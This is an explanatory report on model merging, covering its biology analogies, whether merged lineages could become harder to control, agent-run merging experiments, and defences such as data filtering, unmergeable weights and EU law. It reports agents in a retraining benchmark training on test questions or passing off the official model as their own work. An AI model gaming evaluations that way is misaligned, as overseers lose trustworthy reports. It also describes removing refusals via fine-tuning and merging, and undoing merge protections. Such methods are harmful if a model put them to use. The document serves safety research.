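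Merging, like breeding, also depends on relatedness. People can merge variants of one base model because these usually share a loss basin, but they can't simply average models from distant families. Reordering the neurons can sometimes make it possible to average separately trained models of the same design, but no fix that simple would let a horse and a donkey have fertile offspring.

The number of possible crosses is large. Twelve fine-tunes of one base allow

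2¹² − 12 − 1 = 4,083

different merges of two or more models, before anybody varies the mixing proportions. The subtraction removes the twelve single models and the case in which no model is included. If each fine-tune can be left out, added at half strength or added at full strength, the number rises to 531,416. Crosses between two parents at a time would allow only 66 pairings.

These figures overstate the variety, because merges of the same fine-tunes share most of their weights and often behave alike. Two living parents can also have a vast number of genetically different offspring, while most merging recipes produce the same model every time they are applied to the same parent models.

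Merging can separate good changes from harmful ones, but less cleanly than recombination does. Farn and colleagues averaged fine-tuned models with the original chat model. This restored many refusals and kept the new skills, but it shrank every change, good and bad.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Merging differs from recombination partly because of its arithmetic. A merge can have any number of parents, and in an equal average each parent's changes shrink as more parents are added.

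Merging models by averaging their weights resembles a theory of heredity that biologists abandoned, in which offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that, if heredity worked this way, a rare useful trait would fade before selection could establish it. Suppose one model has a change of 0.4 in a weight that no other model has changed. Averaging it with another model leaves 0.2, averaging the result with a third leaves 0.1, and after five such merges only 0.0125 remains. A living parent passes on a gene whole or not at all, so the gene isn't diluted in descendants that inherit it.

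Averaging also reduces the variation that selection needs. If models in a large population merge in random pairs, the variance of each weight halves every generation, so only about 3% remains after five generations. Further fine-tuning has to add new differences, or the search has to preserve existing ones, as the search by Abrantes and colleagues does.

Gilestro found signs of this dilution on harder puzzles. A merge that averaged three specialists, each with 7 billion weights, scored 41%, no better than the best specialist, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 50%. Task arithmetic at a scale of 1 and TIES can both avoid dilution by passing on a change at full strength. The closest parallel to inheriting a gene may be the DeepSeek Chimera, which took its routed experts whole from one parent.

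Merging also leaves the parents unchanged and available. A living population that loses a gene can recover it only through a new mutation or an immigrant that carries it, but anyone with an old model's files can merge that model again. An invasive hybrid can drive out its parent species, but a merged model doesn't compete with its parents for food or space and can at most draw users away from them.

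People decide which merges to keep, so merging is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. They also choose the training, so the changes to a model are far from random, as the similarity of sibling models suggests. A fine-tuned model passes on what it learned in training, whereas animals don't pass on learned skills through their genes.

A merge happens only when a person runs it or sets up a program to do so. Such a program can be called evolutionary even if no merged model is ever merged again, as in the search by Akiba and colleagues, which evolved only the proportions in which models were mixed.

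### Which predictions hold

The comparison correctly predicts that merging can combine skills from separate lineages. It also predicts that recombination speeds up progress, which Gilestro's longest experiment partly supports. Three lineages started from one base model with 1.5 billion weights. In each of six generations, every lineage learned one new skill from 300 examples, plus 150 examples of its older skills to prevent forgetting. By the end, each had been taught the same six skills in a different order. The table shows the results of different merging rules.

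| Rule | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80 |
| Merge only if the child scores higher than the unchanged parent | 79 |
| Merge every generation with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66 |
| Merge every generation with another lineage | 27 |

Optional merging started ahead of never merging, at 68% against 60%, but the lead disappeared by the end. Merging gave a lineage early access to skills it would have learned anyway. Such a test can't show whether merging helps when no single lineage would learn all the skills.

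The collapse under compulsory merging is a poor match for biology, since many animals reproduce only sexually without degenerating in a few generations. Gilestro first suspected that conflicting answer formats caused it, such as one skill calling for "yes" or "no" and another for "1" or "2". But moving that conflict to an earlier or later generation did not change when the collapse happened. The cause may be the length of training or the number of skills a lineage holds, which rose together in every version of the experiment.

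The evidence only partly supports the prediction that crosses fail as parents grow apart. Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers on different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as their shared base had been trained. Each classifier could no longer recognize the other's classes and scored about 50%, but the model made by averaging them scored 95.5% however long they had trained. When the parents had instead learned contradictory labels for the same images, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97% to 3% as the share of conflicting classes rose. The harm in these tests therefore came from contradictory training rather than distance between the parents. Other studies have found that longer specialist training can make plain averaging worse, so distance may still matter in larger models.

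The bees and the beet hybrids reproduced on their own, while a merged model spreads only if people download it, host it or use it as a parent. These cases therefore don't support the prediction that merged models would spread like invasive hybrids. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck's hypothesis is still a reason to check merged models for new combinations of traits that, like the beet's, make a hybrid more troublesome than either parent.

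### Arguments about natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems could evolve in ways nobody intends because they vary, later systems keep features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour systems that deceive people and seek power, and he thinks many AI generations could pass within minutes. His argument doesn't require recombination, so it applies equally to models that people only copy and fine-tune. Merging would add variation using little compute, although repeated averaging would remove some of it.

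*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) develops the same argument and calls a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One example is a system that helps people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to interpret. A system can have such a trait without wanting to spread, so a merge that becomes popular because it rarely refuses requests could also fit the definition.

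Recombination comes up more directly in work on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose parts and learning rules can evolve. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. According to the technology site Stuff, the researchers compare AI systems that find and absorb outside code to bacteria that pick up genes from other bacteria. Weight merging is more restricted, because it usually needs models with the same base, whereas bacteria can take genes from other species.

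The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary summarises their main recommendation as keeping the reproduction of AI systems under complete and centralised human control. Merging open-weight models already falls short of this, because people start the merges but no central body decides who may run them.

In a 2026 article cited in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat. The article's title calls such AI "domesticated, not feral". That description fits merging today, because people choose the parent models, how to score the merges and which merges to keep. It would fit less well if AI agents chose the parents, ran the merges and deployed the results, with no person deciding what counted as success.

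## Could merging produce lineages that are harder to control than any released model?

Merging could plausibly produce lineages that refuse less and are harder to trace than the models they started from. There is little evidence that it could produce a lineage more dangerous than the best released models. Someone who only wants to remove a model's refusals can already do that by fine-tuning. A more realistic concern is that merging spreads weakened safeguards to models whose makers never meant to weaken them.

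### What "harder to control" means

A lineage is harder to control if people have fewer ways to prevent its models from doing harm or to put things right afterwards. The lineage itself is a collection of files and can't resist control. The table breaks this definition down into five checkable conditions.

| Condition | How to check it | What merging changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses less | Compare its safe-response rate with its parents' rates, on fixed prompts and reworded ones | Often lowers the rate, sometimes restores it |
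| It can do more harm | Run it and all its parents on the same dangerous tasks | Unknown |
| Nobody can recall or correct it | Find out whether anybody can withdraw or update every copy | Recall is no harder, but a correction needs a new merge |
| It has no known maker | Look for a named maker and documented parents | Adds parents to trace |
| Users keep selecting it for compliance | Check whether the variants people reuse most refuse less in each generation | Unknown |

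Developers cannot recall any open-weight model after release, but merging makes flaws harder to correct. If a developer publishes a repaired version of a flawed model, people using the original can switch. But a merge made from the flawed version stays flawed until somebody repeats the merge with the repaired parent, and people other than its creator can do that only if they know the recipe.

The conditions matter most when they occur together. A merge that answers every harmful request does little damage if it has no dangerous knowledge, and a capable merge is less worrying if it reliably refuses such requests and its maker responds to complaints.

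### The argument and its premises

The case for concern rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can withdraw weights that other people have downloaded.
2. Merging can combine abilities from several models.
3. Merging can dilute safeguards.
4. Users keep and share the variants they like, including ones that refuse less.
5. People can repeat these steps, using each merge as a parent of the next.

If all five hold, lineages could gain abilities and lose safeguards over many rounds, and nobody could take the results back.

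The best-supported claim is that nobody can withdraw downloaded weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it offered only as an online service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still run.

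There is good evidence that merging combines abilities for harmless skills, such as solving maths problems in a second language, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does so for dangerous ones.

Merging does dilute refusals in many tests, though averaging a damaged fine-tune with its original model can restore them.

Some evidence suggests that users look for variants that refuse less. Casper and colleagues point out that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. However, the millions of downloads of gpt-oss-120b suggest that many people are content with an official release.

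The effect of this preference depends on its size. Suppose 10% of the models in a family rarely refuse requests, and people reuse these as parents 1.5 times as often as the others. If children resemble their parents, the odds that a model rarely refuses grow by half in each round, and after ten rounds more than 85% of the family rarely refuses. If people reuse such models only 1.05 times as often, the share after ten rounds is about 15%. No published study seems to have measured this preference, and the calculation applies equally to lineages that people copy and fine-tune without merging.

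Models can be merged repeatedly. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line tasks, describes alternating training and merging through several stages. Each merge added weighted changes to a chosen reference model and adjusted the overall size of the combined change. On Hugging Face, a few lineages have nearly 40 generations, but most families have few. A company can test its model after every merge, but when strangers build on each other's merges, no one person checks every step.

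Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because the same model has to gain the ability and lose the refusals. Suppose one merge in five gains a useful ability, three in ten refuse less than their parents, and the two are independent. Then only 6% of merges would do both, though that is still 60 out of 1,000. Whether they produce lineages that are harder to control depends heavily on whether people find those 60 models and build on them.

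Long chains of merges also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Casper and colleagues note that when many people modify and redistribute a model, any one of them can introduce a harmful behaviour, and it becomes difficult to decide who is accountable. Merging can also make it impossible to detect a *watermark*, a hidden mark that identifies a model or its output. They wrote that existing tools had not addressed the problem of tracing merged models' ancestry. The tool modelDNA has since identified the parents of some merged models, but only when those parents were among the candidates it compared.

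### What merging adds to fine-tuning

The most serious objection is that merging is unnecessary. Someone who wants a model without refusals can fine-tune one, and present defences don't prevent this. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning aimed at undoing safety training usually succeeds within dozens of steps. Developers of more resistant training methods often report that their models withstand thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test such models, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo its safety training.

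Merging has four possible advantages over fine-tuning, and they differ in importance.

Standard merges need no training data because the parent models are already trained. This saves effort but may not remove much of a barrier, since Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining training data is a real obstacle to harmful fine-tuning.

Merging also needs less computing power than fine-tuning. For a small model, fine-tuning costs at most tens of dollars more, which would hardly stop a determined person. The difference is larger for a model the size of the DeepSeek Chimera, because fine-tuning all its weights takes many high-end graphics cards. But running the merged model also needs expensive hardware, so not everyone could use a model of this size even though merging is cheap.

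A third advantage is that merging can keep skills that somebody else's training produced. Someone can combine a maths specialist with a model that rarely refuses, without access to either training set. This seems to be the most important difference, because it lets changes move between lineages. A fine-tune passes weakened refusals only to its own descendants, whereas a merge can also bring them into the lineages of its other parents, including those whose makers took care to preserve refusals.

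Finally, merging is easy to automate. *AutoMerge* (2026) describes a search over five merging methods and their settings, and its experiments include language models, image classifiers and a self-driving system.

Merging therefore does little to help someone who deliberately wants one unsafe model. It matters more when many people share and combine models without testing refusals, because the models can then lose safeguards without anyone intending it.

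The comparison could change if developers learn to make fine-tuning much harder to misuse. Casper and colleagues list merging among several modifications that can impair a model's safety and that researchers have not yet tested against tamper-resistant training. There is currently no reason to assume that such training would or would not resist merging as well.

### Small gains, shared bases and limited knowledge

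Another objection is that most merges improve very little on the base model, by about one percentage point at best in the broadest test of public fine-tunes.

A small gain can still matter on a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps and any failure ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 11% of attempts. At 85% per step, it completes 20%, nearly twice as many. But a merge that falls to 75% completes only 6%, and merges usually lose a little of each specialist's skill. Small gains therefore help an attacker mainly if the attacker can test many merges on the task and keep the best.

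The need for parent models to share a base is a firmer limit. Song and Zheng treat merging models of different architectures as a direction for future research, not an available method. Even with a shared base, the results in *ACLArena* (2026) varied unevenly with the proportion of each parent.

This limit prevents abilities from being pooled across all open-weight models, but a family as large as Mistral-7B's still has many models to merge. A family can also gain abilities from outside models through distillation, but that requires a training run, so it loses part of merging's advantage.

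A third limit is that merging creates no new knowledge, so averaging the parents' weights won't supply a fact that none of them has learned. This limit applies less to a lineage than to a single merge, because people can train a model on new data between merges, as the developers of IQuest-Q1 did.

A model can also use information that isn't in its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers. Carrying out a dangerous project is much harder than that, though, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test, on large models, of how well a model without expertise finds and uses such information in complex tasks. If expertise matters as much for models as it does for people searching the web, a merge of general-purpose parents would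 still be at a disadvantage.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If merged models remain about as capable as their parents, the danger they pose depends mainly on how capable the best open-weight models are. So far, those have been less capable than the best closed models, which companies offer only as a service.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average. It combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date.

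"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Requiring the open-weight model's main score to be higher increased the average lag to six months.

The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025.

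The true lag may be longer because, according to Epoch AI, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may underrate open-weight models, since testers often use outside companies to host them and poor hosting may lower the scores.

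According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap on Epoch AI's index has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1. Interconnects cautions that the index tests models in a simple standard set-up, while companies train their models to work with more elaborate software, so the figures may miss differences that matter in practical use.

Computer security is a useful test of the lag because it bears directly on misuse. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared closed models with GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On longer exercises, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The lag was four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months in AISI's earlier internal tests.

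CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed US models. An October 2026 update to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. CAISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so these results don't show whether the gap widened between June and October.

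The lag means a merged lineage is unlikely to be the most capable system in the world. It also gives people some warning, because closed models usually show a dangerous ability first. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would reach that level between August and November 2026.

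New releases also limit how long any one lineage stays dangerous relative to other models. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored 3.4 points more in April. To keep up, a lineage descended from the January model would have needed to gain those points through its own merging and training. People may prefer to start again from the new model, and they usually can't carry old changes across by simple averaging. The old lineage can still do harm, but it adds less risk if a better open-weight model is just as easy to modify.

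Casper and colleagues also think it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed ones. People who can already get the same help from a closed model gain little from a merge, but those whom the closed model refuses, or whose accounts its provider would close, may gain more.

### Merges made by people and merges made by AI agents

Almost all the evidence so far comes from merges that people made or searches that people set up. An *AI agent* is a model that can run commands and work through a long task on its own. If agents chose the parents and made the merges, they could run many more rounds of merging, with less human attention to each one.

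Agents have recently become able to retrain models. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave each agent a small open-weight base model, ten hours on one graphics card and a test to improve on. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 from the US company Anthropic, reached an average score of 23.2%. Before the agents' training, the base models scored 7.5%, while the official versions scored 51.1%. The agents relied almost entirely on fine-tuning, and the analysis of their methods does not mention merging different models.

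Much of the early gain may have come from teaching models to answer in the expected format. Rank and colleagues expected that this alone could raise the average to around 30%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a later system of several agents that reached 39.0%, so the system probably did more than fix the format. *TREX* (2026) and *AutoTrainess* (2026) describe other systems in which agents plan a training run, prepare the data and evaluate the result.

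The clearest documented case of agents merging models dates from October 2026. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 the base model Qwen3-4B-Base and one goal, to maximize its average score on six tasks. The researchers, several of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, provided 32 graphics cards and starter code that included merging tools. They gave no research advice and did not tell the agents to merge.

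At first the agents worked separately. After almost 16 hours, the researchers told them that only the best model from the whole team would count. An agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later. From hour 21, every model that set a new best score was either a merge of several agents' models or trained from such a merge. The table gives the best score among the final model's ancestors at each stage.

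| Stage | What the agents did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Received the raw base model | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuning | Trained on public examples of step-by-step reasoning and other data | 49.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewarded answers that a program judged correct | 61.7 |
| Merging | Averaged models from different agents, then enlarged the combined change from the base | 65.5 |
| Self-distillation | Trained on the merged model's shortest correct answers, then averaged the results | 66.1 |

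The official version of the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 66.4. The two models were also statistically indistinguishable on a second set of tasks that the agents never saw. Matching the official model took 104 hours and cost about $11,800, including $1,074 for the agents.

The merging stage contributed at most 3.8 of the 50 points of improvement. Merging also let agents build on each other's training. The table doesn't show this effect separately, and Zhou and colleagues ran no campaign without sharing, so its value is uncertain. They found that averaging two equally strong models from different lineages gained two to three points in single experiments.

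The experiment also supports the objections to endless improvement by merging. Within the first hour, the agents had all chosen the same large dataset, so their models were closely related. One agent later trained a new lineage on other data, but that lineage scored about 55 while the team's best model scored about 62, and merging it in lowered the logic score. In the last two days, no new training data entered the final model's lineage, and gains slowed. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reviews work that shows a similar lack of variety, in which agents could repair code and repeat training but rarely changed their first strategy in response to results.

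These merges were in most respects easier to control than a hobbyist's. The agents worked in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and could not download other models or change the evaluation. The system recorded every model's parents, so the researchers could trace the final model back to the base model.

Written rules alone would have been a weaker protection. In the experiment by Rank and colleagues, some agents trained on the test questions or replaced the model even though they knew this was forbidden. An automated judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of 84 runs. Another agent repeatedly failed to train its model, then submitted the official version as its own work. Agents that choose which public models to merge might likewise use a parent they were told to avoid, especially if it raised the score.

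None of these papers describes AI agents merging or publishing models on their own outside an authorised experiment. Such an incident might first appear in a news report or a company's disclosure, so its absence from research papers doesn't show that it has never happened.

Nobody tested whether the models in the ByteDance experiment would refuse harmful requests. The six tasks covered maths, logic, coding, knowledge, following instructions and carrying out multi-step actions. The raw base model had not gone through the official version's later training, and the score did not reward agents for teaching it to refuse. The final model equalled the official one on the scored tasks, but it might answer far more harmful requests. A longer search of this kind could therefore select for compliance with harmful requests without any user asking for it.

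## What can developers, hosting sites and regulators do about merged models?

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a base model, hosting sites can record and test merges, and regulators can decide who is responsible for them. Nobody can stop people from merging models already stored on their own computers, so the measures most likely to help apply to the parent models before release, or to merges when people publish them.

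### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base model

Merging adds no new knowledge, so if a developer leaves material about biological weapons out of a base model's training data, merges of that model's ordinary fine-tunes should lack the knowledge too.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this kind of filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They searched the training text for listed terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in. The strictest filter removed the rest. A milder one used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

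The researchers tested the models' knowledge of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general ability did not noticeably change.

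The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This took around 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

This is strong evidence that filtering works better than earlier defences, but it covers a narrow case. The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing text on a whole scientific field can create a durable safeguard, while removing toxic text or text on a niche topic does not. They also cite a test in which filtering was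 ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with further training, reworded prompts and changes to the models' internal activity, but not with merging, so we can only infer how well filtering works against it. The main weakness is that if somebody merges a filtered model with a fine-tune trained on the missing subject, the result can inherit part of what the fine-tune learned.

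That parent would normally have to descend from the same filtered base, and making it would be expensive. The dataset used in the attack is part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its tests, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But only one person has to pay for the fine-tune, and once they publish it, anyone can use it or merge it with another member of the family to add planning or coding skills.

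### Safeguards that resist later changes

Developers can also train a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. One method, circuit breaking, fine-tunes the model so that harmful topics scramble its internal activity while harmless ones leave it unchanged. Filtering protects poorly against dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

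Circuit breaking survives harmless changes to a model less well than filtering does. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

This matters for merging because most parents are fine-tunes made for harmless reasons. Suppose a developer's safeguard is a change to the weights, and each of four fine-tunes keeps only 20% of that change. An equal average of the four also keeps 20%. An equal average of one fine-tune and the developer's original model keeps (100% + 20%) / 2, or 60%. Researchers have not yet tested merging against safeguards of this kind, so it is unknown whether 60% of the change would still stop harmful answers.

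Developers could test merged versions of a model themselves before releasing it. Casper and colleagues recommend testing how a model behaves after deliberate tampering, and merging could be one of the changes tested. A new base model has no public fine-tunes yet, so its developer would have to make a few, for example in maths, medicine and coding. The developer would then merge them in several ways and measure refusals and dangerous knowledge in each merge.

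Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages, with limited access first. This lets developers notice unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. The limited stage would reveal little about merging, because outsiders can't merge a model until they have its weights.

### Weights that break when merged

Some researchers are trying to build models that work normally on their own but stop working when merged. They mostly want to protect developers' intellectual property, but the same methods could keep a model with strong safeguards from becoming part of an unsafe merge.

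Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, rewrite a model's weights without changing its answers. A language model's attention layers multiply "query" weights by "key" weights, so multiplying one set and dividing the other by the same amount leaves the product unchanged. Suppose a fine-tune has a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, with a product of 6. Multiplying the first by 5 and dividing the second by 5 gives 10 and 0.6, which still multiply to 6. Now average it with a sibling whose weights are 2.2 and 2.9:

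| | Query weight | Key weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with the original fine-tune | 2.1 | 2.95 | 6.2 |
| Merge with the rewritten fine-tune | 6.1 | 1.75 | 10.7 |

The real method, MergeLock, uses large random grids of numbers in place of the 5. In most of the tests, merges that included a protected model lost more than 95% of their performance, and attempts to realign the weights recovered only about 5%. The developer can give the grids to chosen users, who can then restore the original weights. An earlier method, PaRaMS, reorders a model's neurons instead. Wang and colleagues report that attackers can often undo the reordering and recover up to 95% of the performance.

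MergeLock may be easier to undo than these results suggest. Fine-tuning usually changes weights very little, so anyone with the public base model knows roughly what the fine-tune's weights were before MergeLock rewrote them. If a query weight is 2.1 in the base model and 10 in the protected one, the multiplier was probably about 4.8. Dividing the query weight by 4.8 and multiplying the key weight of 0.6 by 4.8 gives 2.08 and 2.88. Their product is still 6, and both are close to the base model's weights. With real grids of numbers, the calculation would be larger and small errors could grow, so this attack needs testing.

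Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, build the protection into fine-tuning itself. Their method, TRAP², relies on the fact that merging usually changes the strength of each parent's changes. TRAP² trains the fine-tune to work at full strength and fail at any other. It minimises

J = L(1) − λ × average over s of [L(s) / s],

where L(s) is the loss when somebody multiplies the fine-tune's changes by s, and λ sets how much the training rewards failure at other strengths. Suppose λ is 0.5, and consider only half strength. A normal fine-tune with L(1) = 0.2 and L(0.5) = 0.4 scores 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2. A fragile one with L(1) = 0.2 and L(0.5) = 3 scores 0.2 − 0.5 × 6 = −2.8. The lower score is better, so training moves towards the fragile version.

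Jang and colleagues tested this on eight image-recognition tasks, using adapters, which people often share instead of whole models. In each trial they protected one adapter and merged it with seven ordinary ones. The table shows average accuracy. The model scored 42.5% before any fine-tuning.

| Protection | Adapter used alone (%) | Merge by task arithmetic (%) | Merge by TIES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
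| None | 88.1 | 48.3 | 48.0 |
| PaRaMS, adapted to adapters | 87.6 | 48.3 | 48.0 |
| MergeLock, adapted to adapters | 6.3 | not given | not given |
| TRAP² | 88.1 | 23.1 | 36.5 |

TRAP² was the only one of the three methods that kept the adapter useful and damaged the merge. The other two were designed for complete models, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. The unprotected merge was also poor, less than six points better than the untrained model, so the protection had little to destroy. Even so, one protected adapter out of eight pushed the merge well below the untrained model.

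The protection held up fairly well when the person merging had data from the tasks. After further training on that data, a protected merge reached 45.5%, compared with 56.9% for an unprotected one. The researchers also report that scores on two maths tests collapsed with Llama 3.1 8B, but they say it is an open question whether the protection works on larger and more varied language models. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) tests a third method on versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, as well as an image model. The method lowered the accuracy of merges by up to 90%, while the protected model lost less than 1.5%.

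These methods have three limits as safety measures. First, they protect individual fine-tunes but can't make a whole family of models unmergeable. If the developer of a base model rewrites its weights as MergeLock does, every fine-tune starts from the same rewritten weights, so the fine-tunes still match each other and people can merge them.

Protection is also voluntary. A careful developer might use it, but somebody who publishes a model that rarely refuses has no reason to, and people can still merge that model with any unprotected model built from the same base. People can also bypass protection through distillation, because a protected model still gives normal answers that they can use to train another model.

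Finally, TRAP² blocks helpful merges. Averaging a fine-tune with the original chat model can restore lost refusals, but it halves the fine-tune's changes, and TRAP² makes the model fail at half strength. Someone could also publish a protected adapter to sabotage other people's merges. Jang and colleagues suggest that uploaders label protected models clearly.

### Hosting sites

Most people find models on hosting sites, so these sites can affect many users even though they can't control copies already downloaded. Hugging Face currently relies on information from uploaders. According to Laufer and colleagues, it stores each model's licence, task and any declared parent as tags that anybody can retrieve with a program.

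Hugging Face could identify many of the parent models that uploaders don't declare. When people make a merge on its web page, the site already has the recipe and could record every parent automatically. For other uploads, it could sample the weights and compare them with those of likely parents, as the tool modelDNA does. This would be easier for Hugging Face than for an outside investigator because the site holds the files. Since false matches are possible, it could propose the parents it finds and let the uploader correct them.

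A record of a merged model's parents doesn't show whether the merge is safe, because its refusals can be weaker than those of every parent, so the merge itself needs testing. Testing it on the 1,733 harmful prompts that Hammoud and colleagues used, with answers of about 500 tokens, would require generating about 870,000 tokens. If a graphics card produces 2,000 tokens a second, that takes about seven minutes, plus the time a classifier needs to judge the answers. Testing 100,000 small merges this way would take about 12,000 hours of computing, which a large company could afford. Very large merges would cost much more, so a site might wait to test those until they become popular.

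It is harder to decide what to do with the results. A good score on a fixed list of prompts could give false reassurance. If the site removed every model with a low score, it would also remove base models that researchers need and that developers never trained to refuse. Publishing a model's score and its parents' scores next to the model would inform users without blocking anyone. It would also help people find models that rarely refuse, though uploaders already advertise this in the models' names.

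Removal makes sense for a model that someone built specifically to do serious harm. It can't recall existing copies, but Casper and colleagues note that ending a service can make a model much less accessible. The site should test any models merged from the removed one before deciding whether to remove them too, because a merge that took 5% of its changes from that model may have none of its harmful behaviour. The site should also keep a sample of the removed model's weights, because nobody could later recognise its descendants without one.

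### Who answers for a merge in EU law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the person or organisation that develops the model and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat people who modify someone else's model as providers only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

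A merge comes nowhere near that threshold. The Commission estimates training computing for many language models as

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

For a model with eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Averaging two such models takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, one ten-trillionth of the threshold. If each parent was fine-tuned on 100 million tokens, including that training raises the total to about 10¹⁹ operations, still 1/25,000 of the threshold.

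People who merge public fine-tunes will therefore rarely count as providers. If a merge removed the refusals from one of the most advanced models, the European Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, because the one-third figure is only an indication. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed a third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

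Hobbyists who upload merges for fun may also fall outside the Act, because they may not be making a model available on the market. The Act defines that as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the model is free.

Merging matters more when a company combines its own models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. For a merged model, the Commission counts the computing used to train all the weights that went into the merge. For example, a company might train a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, use another 5 × 10²³ to train each of five specialists from it, and merge the specialists. Each specialist's total would be 8.5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, but the merged model's would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, above it. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks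 and report serious incidents. If the company instead distilled the specialists into a new model, it would not have to count the computing that trained them, but it would have to count the computing used to generate any private training examples.

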